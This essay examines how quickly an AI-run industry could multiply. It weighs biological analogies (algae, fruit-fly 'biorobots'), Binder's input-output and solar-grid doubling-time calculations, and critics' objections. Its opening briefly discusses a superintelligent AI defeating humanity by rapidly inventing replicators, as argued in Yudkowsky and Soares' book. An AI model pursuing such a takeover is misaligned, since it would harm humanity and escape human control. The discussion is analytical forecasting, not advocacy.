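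Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people speeding up the research itself. It finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. Better tools can clearly make research much faster, but the whole project took only 13 per cent less time than planned because researchers had to develop those tools first.

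Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experiments may slow an AI down, but much less than people tend to assume. In the supplement, they guess that a superintelligence could develop this technology, because the work seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They don't estimate how many experiments it would take.

Reviewers disagree about the same step. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer never found it implausible that a much smarter entity would find some way to defeat humanity. That claim is easier to accept than the rapid invention of a replicator, because it lets the AI use any method. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses the book of offering "a daisy chain of thought experiments" in place of evidence. The charge is unfair to the algae example, since anyone can watch algae divide, but it fits the claim that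 little testing would be needed.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* separates two claims that forecasters often treat as one. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts. It is less sure that enough of this AI could build science-fiction technology in a couple of years, since that assumes the main obstacle is a shortage of brilliant workers. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably "figure something out" eventually, but that it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

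Until one of its designs worked, an AI would have to get microscopes, chemicals and automated laboratories from ordinary industry, so it could expand its experiments only as fast as industry could supply them.

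## A proposal to grow robots from fly-sized organisms

Yudkowsky and Soares use algae as evidence that an AI could build a better replicator. In 2025 a commenter on Forethought's note proposed using living replicators directly. AI would design the DNA of small animals like fruit flies, which would multiply on cheap feed and then merge into large living robots called biorobots. The commenter thought this would be easier to develop than nanotechnology, because animals already turn feed into large, capable bodies without a global supply chain.

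The proposal avoids a weakness in the arguments from Drexler onwards. Forethought used the fruit fly only to estimate a maximum growth rate for machines, which left open whether machines made of steel and silicon could grow as living tissue does. In this proposal the growing stock is itself living tissue, so the fly's doubling time applies to it directly, at least until the flies merge.

The proposer assumed that AI could do research about a hundred times as fast as people, but not that it had become vastly more intelligent. One or two years after AI reached that speed, a biorobot workforce could be about as large as humanity and able to double every two days. The robots wouldn't need to think, because AI running on ordinary chips would control them remotely. They would build conventional mines, power stations and chip factories, since the proposer doubted that biology itself could produce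 efficient computers or fusion plants.

### From one gram to a billion tonnes

The calculation starts with 1,000 flies of one milligram each, or one gram in all. The target is ten billion robots of 100 kilograms, which is a billion tonnes, or roughly the mass of all humans and cattle. With a doubling every two days, the time needed is

$$2 \text{ days} \times \log_2\frac{10^{15}\text{ g}}{1\text{ g}} \approx 2 \times 49.8 \approx 100 \text{ days}.$$

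The proposer gave a doubling time of one to three days, which would make the total 50 to 150 days. Laboratory flies have been measured doubling every 2.5 days, which would make it 125 days. The starting stock matters much less, since beginning with a kilogram instead of a gram would save only 20 days. Merging would then add days or weeks, and people and ordinary robots would help with the first batch.

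A critic in another online discussion asked what the flies were for. The world already produces about a billion tonnes of rice straw a year, which would cost $165 billion at $165 a tonne, so a large company could buy the biomass. The proposer answered that the value lay in the designed cell. Making the first few flies would take scarce laboratory equipment, but after that the flies would copy the advanced technology inside them using only feed. Large animals can't double every two days, so without the flies the number of robots would grow far more slowly.

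### Energy and feed

The proposer gave no figure for energy, but a rough one is easy to work out. The last doubling adds 500 million tonnes of flies in two days. Wet animal tissue stores about 6 megajoules per kilogram, so the flies would have to store energy at a rate of

$$\frac{5\times10^{11}\text{ kg} \times 6\times10^{6}\text{ J/kg}}{172{,}800\text{ s}} \approx 1.7\times10^{13}\text{ W},$$

or 17 terawatts. People use roughly 20 terawatts for everything, including transport, heating and industry. The table works backwards and forwards from that point.

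| Day | Mass of flies | Power stored during the latest doubling | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 950 tonnes | 17 megawatts | One very large wind turbine |
| 80 | 1 million tonnes | 17 gigawatts | Seventeen large nuclear reactors |
| 90 | 31 million tonnes | 0.5 terawatts | Over half of all the food people eat |
| 100 | 1 billion tonnes | 17 terawatts | Nearly all human energy use |
| 106 | 8 billion tonnes | 140 terawatts | All the energy that the world's plants and algae store |

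The 17-terawatt figure makes the first billion tonnes seem more far-fetched than it is, because the flies could eat from a stockpile. If they turned half the energy in their feed into tissue, which would be very efficient, they would need about 700 million tonnes of dry feed, or about a quarter of the world's annual grain harvest. Straw would be cheaper, but fruit flies can't digest it, and it contains too little nitrogen. A billion tonnes of animal tissue needs about 30 million tonnes of nitrogen, and a billion tonnes of straw contains less than 10 million. Fertilizer factories could supply the rest, but the proposal would then depend on more than low-tech feed.

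The proposer said that after day 100, the flies could keep doubling every two days, limited only by raw materials and the ability to turn them into power plants and factories. On these figures, that limit would apply almost at once, because three more doublings would need as much energy as all the photosynthesis on Earth stores. The flies would then need a new source of food, such as microbes fed with chemicals made using solar or nuclear power, and they could multiply only as fast as industry built the facilities to produce it.

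A slower doubling time would reduce the power needed but not the total amount of feed. If the flies doubled every two weeks, the last doubling would store energy at a rate of 2.5 terawatts, and the whole process would take almost two years. The finished robots would also need a terawatt of food, more than people eat now, if there were ten billion of them and each used the 100 watts that Forethought assumes for a human body.

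### Merging a hundred million flies

Davidson replied that no animal does what the proposal requires. In metamorphosis, an insect breaks down much of its own body and builds another from the material. He knew of no case in which metamorphosis joined millions of separate animals into one. Each 100-kilogram robot would need a hundred million flies.

The nearest natural example is probably the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. When its food runs out, up to about 100,000 amoebae gather into one crawling body. But the amoebae are single cells, and the body they form is only a few millimetres long.

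Researchers have built something similar from frog cells. According to the Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, tiny living robots designed by computer can swim around a dish, collect hundreds of loose cells and assemble them into new robots. These robots combine the proposal's two parts, AI design and assembly from small units, but they rely on cells already in the dish instead of growing their own material. Boettner's *Toward autonomous self-organizing biological robots with a nervous system* describes living cellular robots that form working nerves, which produce more complex movement. None of these robots comes close to having a body with bones, blood vessels and muscles strong enough for construction work.

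Like Wiblin, Davidson pointed out that larger and more sophisticated organisms reproduce more slowly, and he doubted that engineers could get around this pattern. The proposal would avoid this slowdown during the growth phase, because all the growth would happen while the material was still in small animals.

The robots' large size may still slow production when the flies merge. The proposer expected merging to take days or weeks, as metamorphosis does, but the animals that undergo metamorphosis are small. A fruit fly spends about four days as a pupa. If that time lengthened with the fourth root of body mass, as many biological times roughly do, a body a hundred million times heavier would need about 400 days. The extrapolation is crude, and ready-made cells might save time. Even a 400-day delay would not change the doubling time, since new flies could keep multiplying while earlier ones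 merged. But the first robots would arrive after about 500 days of production instead of a little over 100.

Another commenter worried that merging would produce too much waste heat. Flies that doubled every two days and turned half their feed into tissue would release the other half as heat, about 2 kilowatts per 100 kilograms of flies. That is about 20 times as much as a human body gives off, and flies packed together would cook. But they would stop feeding before they merged, and an insect's metabolism normally falls during metamorphosis, so heat looks like a constraint on the design rather than a reason it can't work. Heat would be harder to avoid on the farms, where the flies would have to grow in thin, well-ventilated layers.

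### Control, parasites and evolution

Davidson also asked how flies would adapt to what the economy needed, given that no one can program a fly's brain. He doubted that designers could encode all the necessary behaviour in DNA.

People can already steer real flies to some extent. A 2025 PNAS paper on "fly microbots" from the Rayshubskiy lab at Harvard's Rowland Institute describes genetically altered fruit flies that follow visual or scent cues. The researchers made swarms walk along chosen routes, trace words on the floor, and haul objects weighing nearly as much as the flies. This works by triggering reflexes the flies already have, so it doesn't give an AI a way to teach them a new task. One commenter suggested giving synthetic flies microwave antennae so that a central AI could direct each one, which would require a quintillion antennae for a billion tonnes of flies.

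The proposer's answer is better: the flies would only have to eat, breed and gather, and AI would need to control only the large robots. But each robot would then need some link between a radio signal and its muscles, and a share of an AI's computing time. The proposer accepted that a shortage of AI to run the robots might hold growth back until industry built more chip factories and data centres. In that case the number of robot bodies could double every two days while the useful workforce grew only as fast as the chip industry.

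A critic noted that other organisms would try to eat or infect the living machines, and would keep evolving new ways to do it. The proposer replied that the robots need only withstand these threats as well as cattle do. That is reasonable for the finished robots but less so for the flies, because a billion tonnes of nearly identical animals in crowded farms would be vulnerable to disease. A virus that copies itself in hours could spread through them well within the hundred days.

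Another reader of Forethought's note raised a dilemma about any organism that makes products on command. If the control mechanism is easy to trigger, parasites will evolve to exploit it. If it is easy to lose, the organism will evolve to lose it, because individuals that ignore commands save energy and outbreed the rest. An organism designed not to evolve would fall behind its predators as they evolved.

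Evolution poses little threat to control of a single batch, because a hundred days is only about ten fly generations. If one of the first thousand flies carried a mutation that let its descendants grow 10 per cent faster by ignoring the signal to merge, they would go through 55 doublings instead of 50. That 32-fold advantage would bring them to about 3 per cent of the final population. Farmers could stop the mutation spreading further by starting each batch from fresh stock, but this would not protect a population that lived for years in the open.

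### Debugging and simulation

The critic who had mentioned rice straw raised the most damaging objection. A programmer can find a fault in software, fix it and run the new version within minutes or hours, but some faults in an engineered organism would appear only after it had been running for weeks or months. The pace of development would therefore depend on how long it took to go from starting a biorobot to seeing it do useful work, and hardly at all on the flies' generation time. Once one biorobot worked, the critic added, making a billion more would be comparatively easy.

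The proposer's timetable of one to two years leaves time for only roughly three to seven tests in a row. Growing a gram of newly designed flies into one 100-kilogram robot takes 17 doublings, or about 33 days. If merging takes three weeks and slow faults take another month to appear, each test lasts 12 weeks. Producing the final workforce takes up about four months of the timetable. Engineers could test many designs at once, but they would not find a fault in the adult robot's muscles until at least one design merged successfully.

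The proposer answered that simulation would replace most of these tests. In the one or two years available, AI would do the equivalent of 100 to 200 years of human research, much of it on software that models living things. Engineers would find faults in simulated flies and robots faster than in real ones. They would still run some experiments over several months, mainly to correct the simulator. Each experiment could then improve every later design as well as the one under test.

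The critic compared this to forecasting weather with DeepMind's machine-learning model, which predicts rain from radar maps. The critic expected a version trained only on British weather to predict American weather worse than conventional models do, however clever its developers were. Two hundred years of work on simulations would help, but perhaps not enough for an organism unlike any in the data.

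The analogy partly supports the proposer. Conventional weather models work in both countries because they calculate how air moves from the same physical laws, and the proposer wanted biological simulators to rely on chemistry and physics too. But the standard method for simulating molecules atom by atom advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating three weeks of development would take about $10^{21}$ steps, even for a single cell. A usable simulator would need large shortcuts, and its developers could learn which ones were safe only by comparing its results with real organisms.

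Another critic called it "a bit silly" to expect near-term AI to design organisms for arbitrary tasks. They argued that building the simulator this required would already take a superintelligent grasp of biology, which would make the question of industrial growth irrelevant. The proposer thought AI of roughly human ability could do it, given enough time and computing power. The critic then granted that the forecast followed reasonably from its premises, but rejected the premises.

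To support the timetable, the proposer would need a simulator that could predict, from DNA alone, faults that appear weeks into the life of an animal unlike those used to build the simulator. A working merger of even a few small animals would also help, since that step has no precedent. The critics would have to show that such predictions stay unreliable even after a century's worth of research, which is hard to show in advance. They do not claim that biorobots are impossible, though. The critic who raised debugging asked only whether biorobots would arrive sooner and more cheaply than ordinary robots.

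At *AI 2027*'s rate of a million robots a month, industry would have 12 million ordinary robots after a year. If that stock then doubled annually, it would take almost ten more years to reach ten billion. Biorobots would reach that number sooner even if they needed five years of debugging, provided that feed and control did not hold them back. This would hold even if the flies doubled only once a week, which would lengthen the hundred days of growth to a little under a year.

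## Binder: calculating the limit from energy and materials instead

Plants also came up in a shorter exchange, under Forethought's note, about how fast solar panels could multiply. One reader thought the note's doubling times were too short. A self-copying factory that runs on sunlight has to collect enough energy to make its copy's panels, so their energy payback time limits its growth. The reader cited a review that put this time at one to four years, depending on the type of panel, and a study of a wind turbine in north-eastern Brazil that put it at about half a year. Aluminium smelters and chip factories can't shut down whenever the sun or wind drops, so the system would also need storage, which takes energy to build. The reader concluded that a factory powered by sun or wind would need years to copy itself.

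Another reader replied that no law of physics requires an energy payback time of a year rather than a day or two, since duckweed can double in about a day or two. The first reader mostly agreed, but said that panels can't become much more efficient, so shortening the payback time means using less energy to make each one. The reader added that this has a practical limit, because a panel too flimsy to survive a windstorm is useless. The commenter lorentz manifold noted that much of the energy goes into the glass, so thin-film panels would have a far shorter payback time.

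The limit applies to present panels, though a one-year energy payback allows a doubling time of about eight months. Duckweed can gather the energy for its own construction within days, but it spends that energy on growing and sends none of it to a factory. Estimating how quickly a power supply could double therefore requires a design for a power supply.

Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, published such a calculation in 2026. It is the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series he posted under the name djbinder. In the first three parts, he estimates growth from production methods that industry uses now or has used before. In July he discussed the series on Forethought's podcast, including which organisms replicate fastest and what people can learn from them, and in August he summarised his case for AI Frontiers.

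### How fast an economy can copy itself

Binder starts with input-output analysis, which records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s. Binder recounts in AI Frontiers that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of per cent. Military planners later used the method to study how fast industry could rearm.

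The latest detailed US tables cover 2017 and about 400 industries. Binder combined them with government figures on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast these wear out. He then calculated the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions. If $x$ lists the yearly output of every industry, that rate is the $g$ for which

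$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx.$$

Here $Ax$ is what the industries use up in production, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminium. $Dx$ is what replaces worn-out equipment, and $gBx$ is the new equipment that every industry needs in order to grow at the rate $g$.

Suppose, for example, that an economy has one industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 6 cents' worth of equipment, and takes 60 cents' worth of equipment to produce. That leaves 44 cents to invest, so the equipment grows at a rate of 44/60, or 0.73 a year, and doubles in about 11 months. With hundreds of industries, the proportions between them matter too, because extra steel mills are no use without the machine shops to turn the steel into more mills.

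Binder's calculation assumes that robots and computers replace all workers. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees. An eight-chip server, with its share of a data centre, costs $425,000 and does the thinking of about 130 employees. The figure of 130 relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years at the rate factories run today.

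Binder revised these costs in May 2026, which moderately lowered his growth rates. The table gives some of the results. "Emergency hours" means the output that factories report they could reach in a national emergency.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency hours | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency hours, costlier mining, construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
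| Machines running all week, costlier mining, construction delays | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency hours, costlier mining, construction delays, some output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Emergency hours, no capital that only serves human workers | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Emergency hours, no such capital, all energy from present solar panels | 0.48 | 1.4 years |

Tables for other rich countries give similar rates. Forethought's starting estimate was also about a year, but Binder was one of the two people who suggested Forethought's main method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

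Leontief's success with steel also gives only limited support to Binder's calculation. Leontief was looking five years ahead in an economy that still made most things the same way. Binder applies the tables to an economy that makes little except machinery, materials, energy and factories, and employs no one. But he describes the result as conservative, because engineers designed the production methods of 2017 around human workers and their wages.

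This calculation uses processes that already run at full scale, so it doesn't need biology as an existence proof. It also includes the mines, mills and power stations that comparisons with animals leave out. It does assume that AI and robots can do every job involved.

### Several years before the first fast doubling

An economy can grow at the Von Neumann rate only once it has the right mix of industries. The United States today produces too many services and consumer goods for that, and does too little mining and heavy manufacturing. In Part 2, Binder models the shift to that mix using a simplified table of 71 industries. In the model, a planner divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity.

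Binder finds that total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Its growth starts slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. In AI Frontiers, he adds that the prices of physical goods would rise at first because investors would compete for machine tools and construction crews, and that more people might work in factories during the boom.

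Part 3 covers faster methods that industry has already used. Removing buildings and equipment that exist only to serve human workers shortens the doubling time to about seven months. Older US tables also give faster growth than the 2017 tables, because production used to need more workers and less machinery, which becomes an advantage once robots make labour cheap.

Fossil fuels would not support this for long. Quadrupling the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would be disastrous for the climate. If industry switched to electricity from current solar panels, the doubling time would rise from seven months to about 17 months. Power generation would then be the slowest industry to copy itself, with a payback time of 1.6 years, while machine tools and steel would each take less than a month. Part 4 is therefore about how much faster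 a power supply could multiply if engineers designed it only for that purpose.

### A solar panel that lasts one year

Binder first considers the energy needed to make a kilogram of each material. Thermodynamics sets a minimum, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that. Decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio, so the main way to shorten the payback time is to use less material.

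Today's panels contain a lot of material because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Durability has little value in an industry that doubles every few weeks, since half of its panels are always less than a few weeks old. Binder therefore designs a panel to last only one year. His design, developed with help from the AI model Claude, is a plastic film like the sheeting farmers spread over soil. Machines would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples.

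Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, would capture the sunlight. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Nearly everything else in the film is there to protect them or hold it together, and the plastic sheets account for about half of the energy that goes into it. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts, allowing for night, dust and heat, so its payback time is

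$$\frac{4.1\times10^{6}\ \text{J}}{40\ \text{W}} \approx 102{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.2\ \text{days}.$$

In theory, the bare film would double in about 20 hours, faster than most duckweed. The reader who cited duckweed was right that it is physically possible to recover the energy used to make the film in a day or two. Windstorms remain a concern because no one has tested such a film outdoors for a year. Binder assumes that the film converts 25 per cent of light into electricity. The laboratory record for this type of cell is 28 per cent, but manufacturers do not yet make such cells on a large scale.

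### Power lines and batteries

The electricity then has to reach the factories. If they are far from the panels, building the transmission system takes more energy than making the panels. In Binder's main example, aluminium lines on steel towers carry power 1,000 kilometres. The wires, converters and towers account for almost two-thirds of the energy needed to build the whole system, and the panels and batteries each account for about half of the rest.

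For storage, Binder chooses batteries that turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. A battery normally takes far more energy to make than it can hold, but iron ore takes almost no energy to supply. These batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them. Lithium batteries return 85 to 90 per cent, but they contain about ten times as much material for each unit of energy stored. The least certain part of the iron design is a catalyst that has to work for a year, which researchers have tested for only some hundreds of hours. Simpler catalysts would cut the return to about 50 per cent.

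Batteries lengthen the energy payback time if the factories are next to the panels, but shorten it if the power has to travel over 1,000 kilometres. Without storage, the transmission line must be large enough for the midday peak even though it stands idle at night, so it needs about two and a half times as much metal as a line with storage. The payback time for the whole system is 10.4 days with storage and 12.3 days without it. If every process reached the thermodynamic minimum, the payback time with storage would be 3.4 days.

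### Delays and the energy in factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the grid to double in about a week if factories took nothing to build and materials moved instantly, but Binder drops both assumptions.

Delays matter because energy is worth more the earlier it is available. If the system doubles every 16 days, a unit of energy spent on copper 16 days before the panels switch on could have become two units by then. With robots working around the clock at a single site, most steps take only hours. The wait for sunrise affects the most energy, since panels finished at dusk produce nothing until morning. Processing delays raise the doubling time only from 7 days to 9.

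The factories have a larger effect because, as Shulman pointed out, fast growth leaves little time to spread their cost. When an industry grows at the rate $g$, the average age of its equipment is only $1/g$. Binder therefore writes the full payback time as

$$T = T_0 + gS, \qquad \text{with } gT = 1,$$

where $T_0$ is the payback time if factories were free and $S$ measures how much energy is tied up in them. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, $T_0$ is 10.4 days and $S$ is 154 days squared. The solution is a growth rate of 5.4 per cent a day, which doubles the system in 13 days.

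To find $S$, Binder calculated how long the plant for each of 36 processes must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days. A factory for the silicon switches in the power converters takes 151 days, so it accounts for 11 per cent of $S$, although making the switches uses only about 1 per cent of the direct energy. Complicated factories therefore limit fast growth the most, even when their products are small.

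Adding the time needed to build the plants brings the result to 16 days. The table compares it with the other three designs.

| Design | Doubling time counting only the grid's own energy | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.2 days | 9 days |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 8.5 days | 23 days |
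| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 7 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that materials spend no time in transit. If each leg of the supply chain takes up to 12 days, the doubling time for all four designs is still between about ten days and a month.

The factory figures are the least secure part of this estimate. Claude sized the plants and estimated build times of two or three weeks for most and five weeks for the hottest furnaces. In Part 1, Binder uses Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build, as an example of best current practice. Using 168 days for every plant in his method roughly doubles the 16-day result, to about a month. Keeping his build times but replacing his lightweight plants with today's equipment gives 32 days. So errors in either input would change the answer by a factor of about two, much less than the difference between the doubling times of a fruit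 fly and a rat.

### What the bound covers

All of these doubling times concern energy. An economy that depends on such a grid could not double faster than the grid does, but it could easily double more slowly. In Binder's tables, an economy using present methods and fossil fuels could grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year. Completely free energy would raise that only to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. To keep up with a grid that doubled every 16 days, the rest of industry would have to copy itself about ten times faster than that.

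This also qualifies Binder's remark that the system could double in about a month even with today's factories. The factories' energy use would permit that rate, but his tables imply that the factories could not multiply that fast.

Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, given the energy they require and their short payback times. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing, and he has no comparable way to calculate their limits from physics. His bound is therefore not very informative about the products that make an economy automatic.

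The grid also could not keep up its fastest growth for long. If it started at 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, and doubled every 16 days, it would reach 100 terawatts in 40 days. By then it would have used up the known reserves of iodine and caesium, both ingredients of the perovskite layers. Seawater could supply iodine at a higher cost, and Binder expects that designs without caesium are possible. At that rate, panels would cover all the land on Earth after about four and a half months.

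### Algae and nanotechnology in the same calculation

Binder accepts that algae prove much faster replication is possible. But algae cannot generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances, so he concludes that nothing like them could power a real economy.

Someone could still harvest algae and burn them in power stations, but photosynthesis captures at most about 5 per cent of the energy in sunlight, a fifth of what Binder expects from his film, and a power station would lose more than half of that as heat. The harvesters and power stations would also have to double along with the algae, and they could double only as fast as ordinary machinery.

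Yudkowsky and Soares use algae as proof that better machines are possible, not as a way to power steel mills, so this does not refute them. Binder answers them by arguing that machines made with atomic precision would still have to store energy for the night, and the strength of chemical bonds limits how much a kilogram of any battery can hold. Their power lines would also face the same electrical losses as ordinary ones. A nanotechnological economy that used storage and long power lines would therefore still take weeks to double its energy supply.

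The exception is an economy that does everything where the sunlight falls. It would need no long power lines, and the main constraint would be the thickness of the solar panels. In that case Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production.

By the same reasoning, Drexler's tiny factories could double every hour on sunlight alone only if they weighed no more than about 10 grams per square metre, a tenth of the weight of Binder's film. This assumes that they captured 40 watts per square metre, like the film, and took 20 megajoules per kilogram to make, which is close to the thermodynamic minimum for plastics. A thin layer of separate machines could be that light. If the machines piled up or joined into something thicker, they would shade one another and double more slowly, however small each one was.

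Binder's range of ten days to a month falls between the doubling times of Forethought's two animals, the fruit fly and the rat. This doesn't confirm the biological estimate, because a rat's doubling time depends on pregnancy and growth, while that of Binder's grid depends mainly on aluminium, steel towers and the factories that make them. Unlike an animal's doubling time, his figure also changes predictably when the design improves, so critics can dispute specific inputs such as the weight of a cable or the life of a catalyst.

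### Chips, demand and the last human tasks

The main objection to Part 1 concerned computer chips. A commenter had expected the most advanced chip factories to be the main bottleneck, and thought doubling their output every year with current technology might be tricky, but still did not expect this to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

In a reply posted as djbinder, Binder distinguished between how fast industry can grow from what exists today and how fast it could grow with the same technology once it had the right mix of factories. Part 1 concerns the second rate. He argued that chip-making is a small share of the capital required, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the broader sectors in his tables.

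The commenter still thought that more money might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly, and that the bottleneck might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another commenter suggested that only the most advanced chips, which need extreme ultraviolet lithography, might pose this difficulty, since it would be much easier to build more factories for older types.

Binder's point about lead times holds for annual doublings but, like the similar argument about mines, fails at much higher speeds. If the economy doubled every 16 days, even factories with a one-year lead time would have to be started for an economy seven million times larger than the current one. To keep pace with the solar grid, the chip industry would have to build its plants in weeks. A small example of the problem appears in Part 4, where Binder had to give up silicon carbide, the better material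 for power switches, because its crystals grow too slowly.

His answer about human labour has a similar limit. In AI Frontiers, he argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move into the remaining jobs. He expects that engineers will probably have automated those jobs too by then. They would have more than four years to do so if production doubled every year, but ten weeks if it doubled every 16 days, and most of the world's workforce would have to change jobs in that time.

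Another reader of Part 1 asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. A commenter replied that factories don't depend on consumers if they mainly build more factories, and that an arms race could absorb any amount of output. The reader agreed this was possible but thought it a very particular scenario, not a normal extension of today's economy. Binder partly allows for consumption. He calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months, and he expects competition to push countries and companies to reinvest more.

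Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on a discussion forum in September 2026, wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the calculations start by assuming that AI and robots can do all the work. Binder writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

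Like Shulman, Binder expects that some country would permit the robots for the wealth they would bring, writing in AI Frontiers that "someone would say yes". The input-output tables inform only part of this political judgement. They indicate how large the reward would be, since a country whose industry doubled every year would have four times the output of an equal rival that started two years later. They can't show whether governments would agree to restrain one another, or how long such an agreement would last.

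## The steps between a fast organism and a fast industry

Binder didn't need organisms because he started from factories that already exist. Writers who start from organisms mostly agree about the biology but use it to set opposite limits. Forethought used the doubling times of fruit flies and rats as an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, treat what organisms do as the minimum that good enough engineers could achieve.

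### Floor or ceiling

An existence proof can supply a floor, but only for machines that need no abilities beyond the organism's own. Adding to the list of things a machine must do can never shorten its best possible time. Let $T(A)$ be the shortest doubling time that physics allows for a system with the abilities $A$. An organism with abilities $O$ and a measured doubling time $t$ shows that $T(O) \le t$. If an industry needs the abilities $I$, then

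$$I \subseteq O \;\Rightarrow\; T(I) \le T(O) \le t.$$

An organism's growth rate is a lower bound on how fast industry could grow only if the organism can already do everything industry has to do, and no known organism can.

A ceiling requires the opposite inequality, $T(I) \ge t$, which an existence proof cannot establish. The inequality would follow if evolution had already found the fastest design for the organism's abilities and if industry needed all of those abilities. Forethought gives a reason to doubt the first condition in a footnote to its argument that robots could match human bodies, where it says it would be surprising if evolution, "a blind search process", had reached the physical limits. If that is true of hands and muscles, it should also be true of reproduction. The second condition is false because industry doesn't need some of a fly's abilities, such as finding a mate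 or escaping from birds.

After a reader objected, a co-author of the note stopped calling the number a "bound" but kept it as an estimate of top speed. The estimate now holds only if engineers gain about as much speed by improving on evolution as they lose by making machines do what flies can't, and no one has measured either amount.

The ceiling would have more support if engineers had to build much as cells do. Smalley thought they would, arguing in a passage quoted under *Grey goo is unlikely* that controlling a reaction atom by atom takes "something very much like an enzyme". A machine full of enzyme-like parts would share many of a cell's limits, so a cell's doubling time would be a fair guide to the machine's. The carbon placements of 2026 count against Smalley's claim because they used no enzymes, though they were also far slower than any enzyme.

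Combining several organisms doesn't produce a better floor. Forethought bases its growth speed on flies. In the same note, it points out that human bodies consist of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so engineers could in principle make humanoid robots without rare materials. Both observations are correct, but a human body takes nearly two decades to grow. No known organism reproduces as fast as a fly and has human hands, and adding more organisms to the argument doesn't show that such a combination is possible.

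### Six requirements

An industry that doubled as fast as an insect would have to supply its own inputs. Full closure may be hard to reach gradually, by making 90 per cent of the parts, then 99, then all of them. Szabo warns that closing the last 1 per cent might open more gaps than it closes. A factory that starts making its own chips, for instance, then needs lenses, very pure gases and the machines that produce both. Continuing to buy the last 1 per cent would not solve the problem either, because a 100-tonne factory that bought in 1 per cent of its mass would need about a million tonnes of bought parts to go through 20 doublings.

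Szabo also thought that the network of industrial operations was too complicated to model in enough detail. Binder's tables have since covered some 400 industries, but they track purchases rather than the individual operations Szabo was concerned with. He added that 3D printers and similar flexible tools bring an economy closer to closure, but with some loss of speed or efficiency. A forecaster therefore can't assume both the closure of a general-purpose workshop and the speed of a specialised production line.

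The system must also make things other than itself. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" whose descendants would multiply, specialise and coordinate as skilfully as the cells of a bird, until they formed an industrial complex that could build cities and plant gardens. He expected people to learn to build such machines in the twenty-first century. Bodies do develop this way, but the cells that do the work are often not the ones that multiply. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* points out that red blood cells don't copy themselves but are made by the bone marrow. Yudkowsky and Soares put their number at about 30 trillion in a human body. Since each lasts about four months, the marrow must produce nearly three million a second. An industry would likewise have to divert capacity from replication to products,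 which would lengthen its doubling time.

Some of those products have to be metal parts and electronics, which no organism makes. Yudkowsky and Soares propose getting around this with proteins that form tiny arms, which could place individual atoms and build in stronger materials. They consider this almost certainly possible and think evolution didn't produce such arms because an arm is useless until it is complete. That explanation is plausible, but it also means there is no natural example of this step, so the case for it has to come from chemistry and engineering.

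The machines must also be able to follow instructions. No one can program a fly's brain, and inserting a human gene into bacteria only makes them produce a particular protein. Building robots with ordinary computers solves this problem completely, but then the supply of computers has to double as fast as the number of robots.

An industry would also have to keep up its growth rate as it grew. A reader of Forethought's note observed that anything spreading through space grows at most with the square or cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth. Suppose an industry spreads outward over land at a steady speed for a time $t$. Its area is proportional to $t^2$, so it doubles each time $t$ increases by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. After 100 days of spreading, the next doubling takes another 41 days, and after 1,000 days it takes 414, whatever the speed. The industry could postpone this slowdown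 by using ships and aircraft to start new sites far away, but only until the sites met.

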